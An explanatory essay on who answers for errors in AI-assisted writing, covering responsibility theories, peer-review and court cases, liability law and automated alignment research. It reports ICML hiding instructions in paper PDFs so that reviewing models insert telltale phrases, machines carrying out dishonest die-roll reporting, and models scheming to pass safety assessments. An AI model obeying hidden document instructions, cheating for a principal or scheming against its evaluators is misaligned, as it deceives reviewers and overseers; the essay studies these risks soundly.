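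Lawsen is accountable either way, because he chose to post a paper that looked like research on a site where researchers share their work. He owed an explanation to readers who took it seriously, and he gave them one. How much blame he deserves depends partly on whether he could have foreseen the confusion. He was surprised to learn how many real submissions look like his parody, which suggests that he didn't foresee it, though someone who reviewed papers regularly probably would have.

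No referees reviewed the joke before Lawsen posted it. He thanks three people, as well as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, for comments, but doesn't say when they commented or what they saw. Dated copies of their comments would show whether any of them had warned him about the calculation before he posted the joke.

Many readers took the reply seriously. VentureBeat presented it as a new paper in the debate and stressed that a reasoning model had co-authored it. Some readers had little reason to suspect a joke, and one of its objections to Apple's paper was sound. Those who shared it after Lawsen had explained himself had less of an excuse, and Marcus complained that many people were still circulating it as a convincing rebuttal.

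In November, five months after that explanation, Shin's machine-learning journal club in Austin discussed the reply as genuine work by Anthropic researchers. Shin posted a correction six days after publishing his account of the meeting, when a colleague at Anthropic told him about the mistake. He wrote that he should have checked the source more carefully, and left the original discussion beneath the correction so readers could see what the group had believed.

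## Why does responsibility spread until nobody holds it?

Hsu and Lawsen signed their papers, so critics knew whom to ask. The training report passed through more people. The analyst can say that the model chose the comparison, and the editor can say that her job was the prose. The colleague can say that he checked the figures, and the director can say that she relied on the other three. All four may be telling the truth, but the city still has no one who accepts that preventing the mistake was their job. Philosophers described this problem in computing long before language models existed, but they disagree about whether blame disappears or falls on the wrong person.

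### Many hands and the Therac-25

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, as Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. A 1994 version of her argument, which Weckert reprinted in *Computer Ethics* (2007), opens with a teacher asking her class who shot a spitball at her. A boy raises his hand. He has met the demand of accountability by answering for what he did, whether or not he meant to hit her. Nissenbaum worried that nobody answers for the harm when computer systems cause it.

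She identified four barriers. The last column of the table applies them to the training report.

| Barrier | How it hides who should answer | In the training report |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | The people who make the decisions are not the ones whose acts directly cause the harm | The analyst set the question, the model chose the comparison and the director released the result |
| Bugs | People treat errors as a natural hazard of software | "Language models make mistakes" |
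| The computer as scapegoat | One explanation ends the search for others | "The AI got it wrong" |
| Ownership without liability | Companies claim rights over their software but disclaim its faults | The model's provider leaves the checking to the user |

Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six cancer patients between 1985 and 1987, three of whom died. The software contained at least two serious errors. The manufacturer had also left out the hardware safety locks used in earlier models, tested the system poorly and exaggerated its reliability. The technicians who entered the doses were closest to the harm, but they hadn't made any of those decisions. Everyone else was further from the harm and could blame someone closer to it.

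Nissenbaum thought investigators should assume that someone is accountable until careful inquiry shows otherwise. Like Baum and colleagues, she also thought that several people can each be fully accountable.

She was also wary of calling errors inevitable. Engineers built the Tacoma Narrows Bridge to the best specifications of its day, so analysts tend not to blame anyone for its collapse. But NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite knowing that its seals had limitations, which critics rightly call reckless. Cooper and colleagues point out that machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because some errors are part of how it works. If a developer promises that a skin-cancer detector will be right 94% of the time, they can excuse any particular wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%.

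But a known error rate is also a warning, so an analyst who knows that models often accept false premises and still releases an unchecked draft is closer to NASA than to the bridge's engineers.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Nissenbaum thought that blameworthy people usually exist but are hard to identify. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that sometimes there are none.

His argument starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house during normal use of a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

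Machines that learn during use don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The building's owner couldn't have predicted it either. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either for the lift's behaviour, though he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

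Matthias argues that expert supervision is not a workable remedy for a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. If an expert were available to check everything each machine did, he says, nobody would need the machine.

That objection is weaker for a co-written analysis, because an editor is available and a draft can save her time even if she checks it properly. The objection still has some force, because checking an argument can take nearly as long as writing one, and a manager who wants the savings may not pay for the check. But by the reasoning of Baum and colleagues, the manager is then responsible for skipping it.

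### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She found a different problem, in which blame falls on a person who had little control over what the system did. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a summary of her idea by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

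With the Therac-25, the technicians were the operators closest to the failure. In co-written work, the person closest to an error is usually the editor, who was the last to change the text. If her manager gave her 20 minutes for a 60-page report, blaming her protects the manager and the company that supplied the model.

| Account | Who deserves the blame | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Often several people | Often nobody |
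| Responsibility gap | Nobody | Nobody, if society is fair |
| Moral crumple zone | Mainly people with more control | The nearest operator |

Nissenbaum and Matthias therefore both expect harm that nobody answers for, while Elish expects someone to answer for more than their share. These predictions can all hold for one report at different times. While the bad comparison stays internal, everyone may agree that nobody was to blame. If a newspaper finds it, the city may need someone to blame and could settle on the editor, whose name is in the file.

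### Objections that a reviewer can't defend

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes a problem that can arise even when a responsible person is easy to identify and had plenty of control. Its main example is peer review. One reviewer works out her own objections to a paper and uses AI to improve the wording. Another submits AI-generated objections without being able to evaluate or defend them.

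Suppose the second reviewer's report includes the claim that the experiment needs another control group. The researchers reply that the control would make no sense for their design and ask what he had in mind, but he doesn't know. If he doesn't admit this, they may spend months on a pointless experiment. The claim is an unowned judgment, because it affects other people's work and nobody can defend it.

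According to the paper, an objection that comes from a model is acceptable if the reviewer has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from his own understanding.

None of the three older accounts quite fits this case. The reviewer is easy to find, he could have read the paper more carefully, and he deserves the blame he gets. He is still accountable, since he agreed to review the paper. But no one can explain the judgment, as accountability requires.

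A judgment is unowned when nobody is "prepared" to stand behind it, but "prepared" can mean willing or able. Whether the reviewer is able to defend the judgment is the better test, because it is easy for him to be willing to repeat what the model wrote until someone asks a hard question.

To prevent such cases, the paper recommends *judgment ownership checkpoints*. An institution picks the few decisions that matter most, such as a review's verdict on whether the work is new, and requires someone to understand, endorse and take responsibility for each. For the training report, one checkpoint would be the choice of comparison group. This is much less work than examining every prompt, but people can still carelessly tick a box saying they understand a decision when they don't.

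This position paper has no data on how often reviewers submit objections they can't defend, but it cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms that suggest why such judgments stay hidden. Journalists often kept their use of AI private because colleagues might see it as laziness or poor editorial rigour. An editor who doesn't know that a story's angle came from a model has less reason to ask whether the journalist thought about it.

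### Signing text that doesn't feel like yours

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) measured some of the attitudes behind this in two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people used AI to produce personalised text. Participants didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of what the AI had written, but they didn't publicly name the AI as an author either. The paper, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, is named after this mismatch.

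He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, add that the texts were postcards to a friend and that people were less likely to declare an AI's involvement than another person's. Many participants nevertheless thought disclosure should be mandatory, 43.3% in the first study and 61.5% in the second.

A postcard carries little risk, and the effect concerns credit for text, not errors in it. People can feel that a text isn't theirs and still accept responsibility for it, as the programmers in the study Camargo cites seem to have done. But because of the effect, readers can't infer from a signature that the signer feels like the author.

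He and colleagues asked how much credit an AI deserves compared with a person who does the same work. They surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company, all of whom had used generative AI. Of these, 77 imagined writing something at work with an AI system, and the other 78 imagined writing it with a human colleague. Participants then rated the authorship on a seven-point scale from −3 (the participant was the sole author) to 3 (the partner was the sole author), with 0 meaning equal authorship.

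| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Elaborated on ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Wrote the full text on request | 2.05 | 2.70 |

The AI got less credit in every row, although the difference for new ideas could be due to chance. The scale divides authorship between the participant and the AI, so less credit for the AI meant more for the participant.

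Some participants gave accountability as a reason. One argued that whoever makes the final decision to publish bears some responsibility and so deserves some credit. Another often followed up with authors and wanted a human to contact.

He and colleagues asked only about credit. If people treated blame the same way, they would accept more of it for an AI's mistake than for a colleague's, but someone might claim the credit when a report succeeds and mention the AI when it fails. The scenarios were also hypothetical and addressed the participant as the writer, which probably raised the share of credit participants gave themselves.

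### Whom do workers blame?

*Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey about blame. TRADESAFE, a company that sells workplace safety equipment, polled 514 American workers in industries such as manufacturing, construction and warehousing. Each worker read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake and was randomly told that a person had written it, that AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it.

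| How the procedure was produced | Blamed company leaders or the safety department |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 49% |
| Drafted by AI and reviewed | 39% |
| Drafted by AI, not reviewed | 56% |

When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, only 9% of these workers blamed the employee who had handled the document, so they didn't generally use the nearest person as a crumple zone. But they were judging what was fair, and many had reason to sympathise with the employee. A company deciding whom to discipline might judge differently.

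If the three groups were about the same size, the 17-point gap between reviewed and unreviewed AI drafts is too large to be chance, but the 7-point gap between unreviewed AI drafts and human-written procedures could easily be chance. Review therefore seems to have mattered more than whether a person or AI wrote the draft.

Tilo doesn't report who got the rest of the blame when someone had reviewed the draft. If it went to the reviewer, adding a review moved blame away from the people who ran the process. That would be fair if the reviewer had the time and knowledge to find the mistake. Otherwise the reviewer would be a crumple zone, and the company would have a reason to appoint reviewers to take the blame.

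### Getting a machine to cheat without asking it to

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by setting its goal anywhere between accuracy and profit, and fewer than one in five chose to be fully honest.

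By choosing a goal, participants could profit from a lie without specifying it. An analyst can do something similar by asking a model for "the strongest case that the scheme worked". Her request makes a bad comparison more likely without asking for one, and she can be sincerely surprised when someone finds it.

This last step is an inference, because the experiment shows that people cheat more when they can delegate vaguely, not that they become more careless about reasoning. The participants also knew which number was true, whereas an analyst may not know whether the scheme worked.

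### When two checks are worse than one

Responsibility can also get lost among people who all mean well. In another article in Weckert's anthology, the computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn imagines a government that orders a cheaper accounting system. The engineer who designs the screens includes every required field, the manager confirms that nothing is missing, and the system passes its acceptance test. But the fields are in a different order from the clerks' paper forms, so the clerks have to jump between screens to enter one form. They complain, and the government goes back to the expensive system. The engineer could say that someone should have given her the forms if they wanted the screens to match.

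Each person did a defined task and assumed someone else was looking after the rest. People working on a co-written analysis can easily make the same assumption. The writer may send a rough argument because a reviewer will look at it, while the reviewer concentrates on presentation, assuming the writer has checked the argument. The model's provider may rely on both of them to catch errors, and a busy analyst may assume the provider tested the model on work like hers.

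Skipping a check can be reasonable from each person's point of view. An editor who trusts the reviewer to catch most serious flaws expects little harm from skipping her own check. But if the reviewer trusts her in the same way and skips his too, every flaw gets through.

A second check can lose its benefit if each checker relaxes because of the other. Suppose an editor and a reviewer miss errors independently. If each catches 60% of errors, 16% get past both. If each relaxes and catches only 30%, 49% get past both (0.7 × 0.7), more than the 40% that one careful person working alone would miss. Two checkers do worse than that one person here once each catches less than about 37%.

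These catch rates are invented, and the evidence for mutual relaxation in co-written work is indirect. The best evidence comes from TRADESAFE's survey, in which 74% of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents before use. Only 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals said the same. The leaders may have relied on reviews that often didn't happen.

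There are other explanations. The respondents probably worked for many different companies, and frontline workers may not see reviews that do take place. The safety professionals' answer is harder to explain away, since they would normally know about such a review, though the survey may have included few of them. Even if the leaders were wrong, the survey doesn't show that they became less careful as a result.

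People also miss errors when no one else is going to check. The physicians who edited AI-drafted messages missed about two-thirds of the serious errors, even though the next person to read each message would have been the patient. Automation bias may explain this, since the physicians had no later reviewer to rely on.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give editors the same drafts with planted errors, telling half of them that a specialist would review the result and half that it would go straight to the client. They would then give reviewers identical reports, telling only half that an editor had already checked the reasoning. If people caught fewer errors when told of another check, that would show that they do relax, and the size of the drop would show whether the second check was still worth having. None of the experiments on credit, ghostwriting or blame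 varied what people were told about other checks.

### Is this any different from ghostwriting?

A sceptic could say that nothing new is happening. Politicians read out speeches that others wrote, executives sign their assistants' memos, and some scientific papers have hundreds of authors. Nissenbaum wrote that the problem of many hands also affects big business, government and the military. Weckert similarly thinks that computer ethics in general raises old moral questions in new ways.

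Much of this is right. A minister who makes a false claim in a speech has to answer for it, and few people would accept "my speechwriter got it wrong" as a full excuse. A director who signs an AI-drafted report is in the same position. And when a paper has hundreds of authors, most of them can find it hard to defend a judgment in it, even if no AI was involved.

The analogy fails because the cases differ in who did the reasoning. When an assistant drafts a memo, at least one person has thought about the argument. The assistant can explain why he chose the comparison group, and a bad choice could hurt his reputation. Even in a paper with hundreds of authors, somebody normally did each part. In the training report, no person may ever have thought about the comparison group.

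Human helpers are also more likely to refuse dishonest instructions. An executive whose assistant objects to a misleading memo at least has to overrule the assistant to send it. Köbis and colleagues found that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, though people didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. Telling the machines not to cheat on the specific task reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

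Ghostwriters and assistants are expensive, so they have mostly worked for people at the top, and someone else usually checked the work. Now the analyst, the editor and the reviewer can each hand their part to a model, possibly the same one. Nobody used to hire a ghostwriter to review a paper, so ghostwriting has no real counterpart to the reviewer who submits objections he can't defend.

Even in 1996, a director who signed a consultant's report often couldn't have defended its reasoning. But she could phone the consultant, and he would have had to defend it or admit that he was wrong.

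## Whom do journals, courts and employers hold to account?

Most institutions decide before anything goes wrong that whoever signs a text answers for all of it, including the parts a model wrote. Journals apply this rule to authors, and courts apply it to lawyers. When a consultancy publishes a report, the public mostly holds the firm named on the cover responsible.

### Why a model can't be an author

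The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many medical journals follow. Its *Use of AI by Authors* rules out chatbots as authors because they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. It concludes that humans are responsible for any submitted material that AI helped produce. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) adds that AI tools can't be authors because they are not legal entities and so can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences.

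arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, adopted the same rule in January 2023. UKSG (2023) reposted the announcement, which points out that a program can't agree to the site's terms and conditions. (This is the rule that made Lawsen take Claude's name off his joke paper.) A model that never made a mistake would still fail COPE's legal test, so better models won't become authors unless the law or the rule changes.

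The rules on whether people may use AI to write are a separate matter, and they are loosening. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now use it if they disclose it and remain fully responsible for the work.

Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *ChatGPT continues to make headlines* (2023) reproduces arXiv's policy, under which authors "each individually take full responsibility" for everything in a paper. But some physics papers have thousands of authors, and arXiv doesn't intend to suspend them all for one person's carelessness. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv would instead let the collaboration identify and punish the member who posted the paper without clearance.

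### Penalties for unchecked text

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors who plainly haven't checked what a model wrote will lose the right to post for a year. FlowingData (2026) quotes him as saying that in such cases "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the year is up, according to Research Information, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will.

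Sigurðsson describes a milder version, in which arXiv asks only some authors for peer-reviewed work after the suspension and usually lifts the restriction after three such papers. Other penalties are for not disclosing AI use. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if the authors used AI extensively and didn't say so, and ICMJE warns that nondisclosure can count as misconduct.

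arXiv's threshold is "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, or a leftover remark in which the model asks the author to fill in the real numbers. This protects careful authors from false accusations. But it also means that the penalty hardly touches faulty reasoning. The training report has correct figures and could have perfect references, so nothing in it would prove that nobody checked the comparison. Even for invented references, research integrity experts told Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) that arXiv may be unable to police the rule at scale.

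### Testing whether authors understand their papers

For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video in which an author explains the work. Its organisers worry that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the solution. Authors may use AI freely if they disclose substantive use, but each can submit at most five papers, which must be public and carry their names.

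The video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. An author has to give the talk on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but STOC lets them reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

This comes closer to testing whether someone can defend the argument than any penalty for invented references does. It may also prevent some errors, since an author who has to explain a difficult step aloud could notice that it doesn't work. But an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, and nobody interrupts the recording to ask questions. Only one author has to appear, so the video shows little about the others. An oral examination would be a much better test, because an examiner can ask why the obvious alternative fails.

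The main argument for a recording is that it takes less work than a live examination. STOC's public list contains 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly more than the organisers had predicted. Watching every video once would take between 555 and 833 hours, a manageable six to eight hours or so for each of the 99 committee members. Scheduling 1,665 live examinations with suitable experts would be far harder. The organisers call the rules experiments, and STOC presents the video as a way to ensure that speakers at the conference can answer basic questions about their own papers.

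### Catching reviewers who used AI

ICML, another machine-learning conference, created two policies in 2026 because some reviewers wanted to use AI and some authors didn't want it used to review their papers. Policy A banned language models. Policy B let reviewers use one to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper or suggest criticisms. Reviewers were fully responsible for their reviews under either policy.

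The organisers enforced Policy A by hiding instructions in the PDF of every paper, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The instructions, which a model would read but a person wouldn't see, told the model to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer had less than a one in ten billion chance of using a given pair by accident. Someone also checked every flagged review by hand.

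ICML found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI had used it in 795 reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected the 497 papers that depended on them. The rejections also affected co-authors who had followed every rule. That is harsh, but it gives co-authors a reason to choose their designated reviewer carefully.

The true number of violations was probably higher. Most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but reviewers could avoid detection by rewording the output, and the method became public early in the review period.

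Agarwal and colleagues say they weren't judging the quality of the flagged reviews. A reviewer who worked out her own objections and had a model polish them could lose her paper, while the test would not catch one who skimmed the submission and wrote a careless review himself. This is a fair way to enforce a promise, but it reveals little about whether anyone can defend the review. Policy B addresses that more directly by forbidding reviewers to delegate their judgment, but such delegation is much harder to detect.

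| Measure | What it catches | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv's suspension | Invented references and leftover remarks from a model | A bad argument with real references |
| ICML's hidden phrases | AI text pasted into a review | Reworded AI text, or a careless review by a person |
| STOC's video | An author who can't explain the paper | A well-rehearsed explanation of a wrong result |

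### Nine bad citations in *Lacey v. State Farm*

Under a US federal court rule on signatures that predates AI tools, a lawyer who presents a document certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In a 2025 insurance dispute, several lawyers each left that inquiry to someone else.

Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in her lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. They filed a ten-page brief arguing that State Farm should have to hand over certain documents. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. The US District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as special master to handle the dispute. His order attaches sworn statements from three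 of the lawyers.

| Lawyer | What he did | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Partner at Ellis George | Used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Google Gemini to research an outline, and later approved the draft | Someone had checked the citations |
| Associate at K&L Gates | Wrote the draft from the outline and checked the cases he had found himself | The outline's citations had already passed a check |
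| Partner at K&L Gates | Made high-level comments on the draft | The final stage would include a citation check |

The Ellis George partner was busy preparing for a trial and didn't tell the others that he had used AI, and they didn't ask. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. Their assumptions were understandable, but together they meant that nobody checked the outline's citations.

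Wilner found the brief persuasive until he looked up two of the cases and couldn't confirm them. He emailed the lawyers, who sent a new version within about two hours. They had fixed those two citations but left about half a dozen other AI errors. In the covering email, they said the two references had been "inadvertently included", but they didn't mention AI.

He faulted the lawyers for using AI without disclosing it, failing to check the citations and, perhaps worst, sending back a defective brief after a clear warning. He concluded that together they had acted recklessly, in a way tantamount to bad faith. He struck out the briefs, refused the request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay State Farm $31,100, made up of $26,100 for his fees and $5,000 towards its legal costs.

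The firms were jointly liable, so State Farm could collect the whole sum from either, and Wilner didn't need to divide the fault between them. Dividing it would have been difficult. Wilner wrote that K&L Gates resubmitted the brief, but its partner swore that the Ellis George partner filed the new version and that K&L Gates only sent the email. The Ellis George partner couldn't say whether an AI tool had produced the false material or whether he had copied his research wrongly. Wilner blamed the AI tools, but the firms had a duty to check the citations in either case.

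No individual lawyer paid a penalty. Wilner called the affair a "collective debacle" and thought the lawyers had admitted their mistakes fully and sincerely. There is a good case for this result. The partner who wrote the outline accepted most of the blame, but a routine check at either firm would have caught his errors, and the firms are in the best position to require one. Their client, Lacey, didn't have to pay either, but she lost her request for the documents because of a mistake Wilner agreed she hadn't made.

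The lawyers argued that the brief had stated the law correctly despite the false citations. Wilner accepted that the invented material was close to correct, but thought this a weak defence. So the court imposed a penalty over a brief whose legal reasoning may have been mostly sound, whereas a brief with genuine citations and a bad argument would normally lose without a penalty.

### KPMG's report on AI

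A firm that publishes a report may not have to answer to a judge. In June 2026, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, withdrew a report called *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*. According to The Decoder's article *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the report contained false claims about how UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London used AI.

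GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, found the errors, and the *Financial Times* verified them. By GPTZero's count, reported in EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*, only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 referred to a real source but reworded its title or invented details about it. GPTZero profits from publicity about AI errors, but the case against KPMG doesn't depend on GPTZero's claims, because all four organisations disputed what the report said about them.

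According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, the firm is investigating. Outsiders don't know how the errors got in, though the sloppy sourcing suggests careless use of AI search. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 28 October 2025, so the report was probably public for about seven months before KPMG withdrew it.

KPMG lost some of its reputation, but the coverage mentions no refund or fine. The report was marketing, so no client had paid for it. In 2025, an academic found invented references in a report that Deloitte had sold to the Australian government for about A$440,000. Deloitte had used AI to prepare the report and refunded part of the fee. A client with a contract can demand its money back, but someone who merely read and believed KPMG's report would find it hard to demand anything.

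City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* also mentions that EY withdrew a study of loyalty programmes in May, and that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge in April. In all these cases, the public heard about false facts or references. UBS could complain because it knows whether it runs the AI system that KPMG described. If KPMG had described the system accurately but drawn a bad conclusion from it, UBS might not have complained, and a search for fake citations would not have caught the mistake.

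### When can the model's developer be liable?

The signature rule determines who is held responsible first, but it doesn't always protect the company that built the model. Two recent laws affect when that company may have to pay.

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars these defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new right to sue. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case, and defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to someone else.

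Suppose an outside firm had written the training report for a Californian city, which then sued both the firm and the model's developer. Neither could defend itself by saying the model chose the comparison on its own, but the developer could argue that the firm's editor should have caught the mistake. The city has a contract with the firm and probably none with the developer, and negligence law often doesn't compensate people whose only loss is financial. The firm would therefore be much more likely than the developer to pay.

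The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't negligent. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the person shows that it is likely. The directive became law in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into effect. It applies to products that go on sale after that date.

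The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. Only individuals can claim, and purely financial losses don't count. A city that wasted money on a training scheme therefore couldn't recover it under the directive.

A patient might hold an AI developer to account. If a physician in the EU sent a real family the AI draft that mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug, the family could argue that the drafting system was defective. The physician's failure to catch the error wouldn't reduce what the developer owed the child, although the developer could try to recover some of the money from the physician.

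One serious obstacle for the family would be the directive's preamble, which says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held, under the older directive, that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An AI developer could argue the same about a bad draft. The family could reply that their complaint is about the software that keeps producing such drafts. That seems the better argument, but courts haven't settled the question.

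### Should someone who can't check the work sign it?

One objection to making signers answer for everything is that some can't check what they sign. A director with no training in statistics, for example, can't tell whether the comparison group is sound. Making her liable gives the city someone to blame but doesn't improve the report. She may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for whoever chose the model and set the deadline.

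The usual reply is that someone who can't judge an argument shouldn't sign it. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* supports this for research, because it says the named members of a large group should be able to take public responsibility for the work. Readers take a signature to mean that someone vouches for the argument, so if the signer can't judge it, readers are relying on a check that never took place.

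The reply is convincing when people are free to refuse. Nobody has to submit an AI-generated proof to STOC, and a researcher who can't follow one can look for a co-author who can. The objection also doesn't apply to many of the cases that end in punishment. The lawyers in *Lacey* could have looked up 27 citations, but they hadn't clearly decided who would do it.

But the reply is too strict if it means that every signer must understand every step. A doctor and a statistician can write a good paper that neither could have checked alone. The doctor needs to know that the statistician has checked the analysis and will defend it, and can reasonably rely on that. Relying on a model's draft is different because there may be no person who has checked the analysis. A reliable method can sometimes substitute for understanding. If a computer has checked a proof in Lean, a mathematician could take responsibility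 for the claim that the formal statement matches the original problem, though at STOC she would still have to explain the proof on video.

The training report's director could do the same by having a statistician check the comparison and sign for that part, while she signs for the decision to release the report. If she can't find a statistician, she could state on the first page that nobody has checked whether the two groups were comparable. The city might then decide not to rely on the report, which would be better than trusting an unchecked comparison because she signed it confidently.

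Refusing is much harder for a junior analyst whose manager wants the report by five o'clock. If she says she can't assess the comparison and the manager tells her to sign anyway, the manager has chosen to release unchecked work, and the employer should bear the consequences. For this to work in practice, the employer would have to let staff record what they couldn't check and protect them when they refuse to sign.

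## What does this mean for alignment research done with AI?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend and checking whether they do. AI models now carry out much of it. In January 2026 Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all of the research code there. A bad inference in alignment research could lead a company to release a dangerous model because it believes the model is safe, which would be worse than the city wasting money on a useless course because of a bad inference in its training report.

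### How honest researchers could reach the wrong answer

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examine a popular plan for keeping advanced AI safe. Developers use today's AI agents to help study the next model. If that model seems safe, they use it to help study the one after, and so on. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research has a hidden goal. Deliberate sabotage would make the problem worse.

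They sort research tasks by how well people can check the results.

| Kind of task | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Success has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer | Proving a theorem |
| Fuzzy | Clear criteria are lacking, and reasonable experts may disagree | Deciding what a research paper implies |
| Hard-to-supervise fuzzy | Clear criteria are lacking, and people's judgment of the result is systematically flawed | Deciding how far an honesty test predicts a model's behaviour after release |

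Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though few could write down exactly what makes it a picture of a bus.

Two of the hardest tasks come near the end of a safety assessment. Developers can't safely release a powerful model to find out whether it is dangerous, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests. The first task is to judge how much these substitutes show, and the second is to combine the results of many studies into one estimate.

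Scientists in other fields also make bad judgments, but they usually get a chance to correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and the theory of relativity forced them to drop the idea. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct their mistakes in time, because the evidence that they assessed a model too optimistically could be the harm it does after release.

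### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave and each suggest that the next model is safe. They give no figures, but a made-up example shows how much a shared assumption can matter.

Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone studies it. Each study reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. All ten studies report "safe". If the studies are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. The odds become 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, which leaves about a 0.002% chance that the model is unsafe.

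Now add a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case each study reports "safe" 90% of the time whatever the model is like. The probability that an unsafe model passes all ten studies is then

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0349.

A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.3487. The chance that the model is unsafe, given ten "safe" results, is therefore

0.0349 ÷ (0.0349 + 0.3487) ≈ 9%.

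That is over 5,000 times the first estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. More studies of the same kind barely help, and the reliability of the assumption matters far more. Three "safe" results would leave a 12% chance that the model is unsafe, and either ten or a thousand would leave 9%.

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Chance that the model is unsafe after ten "safe" results |
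|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 23% |

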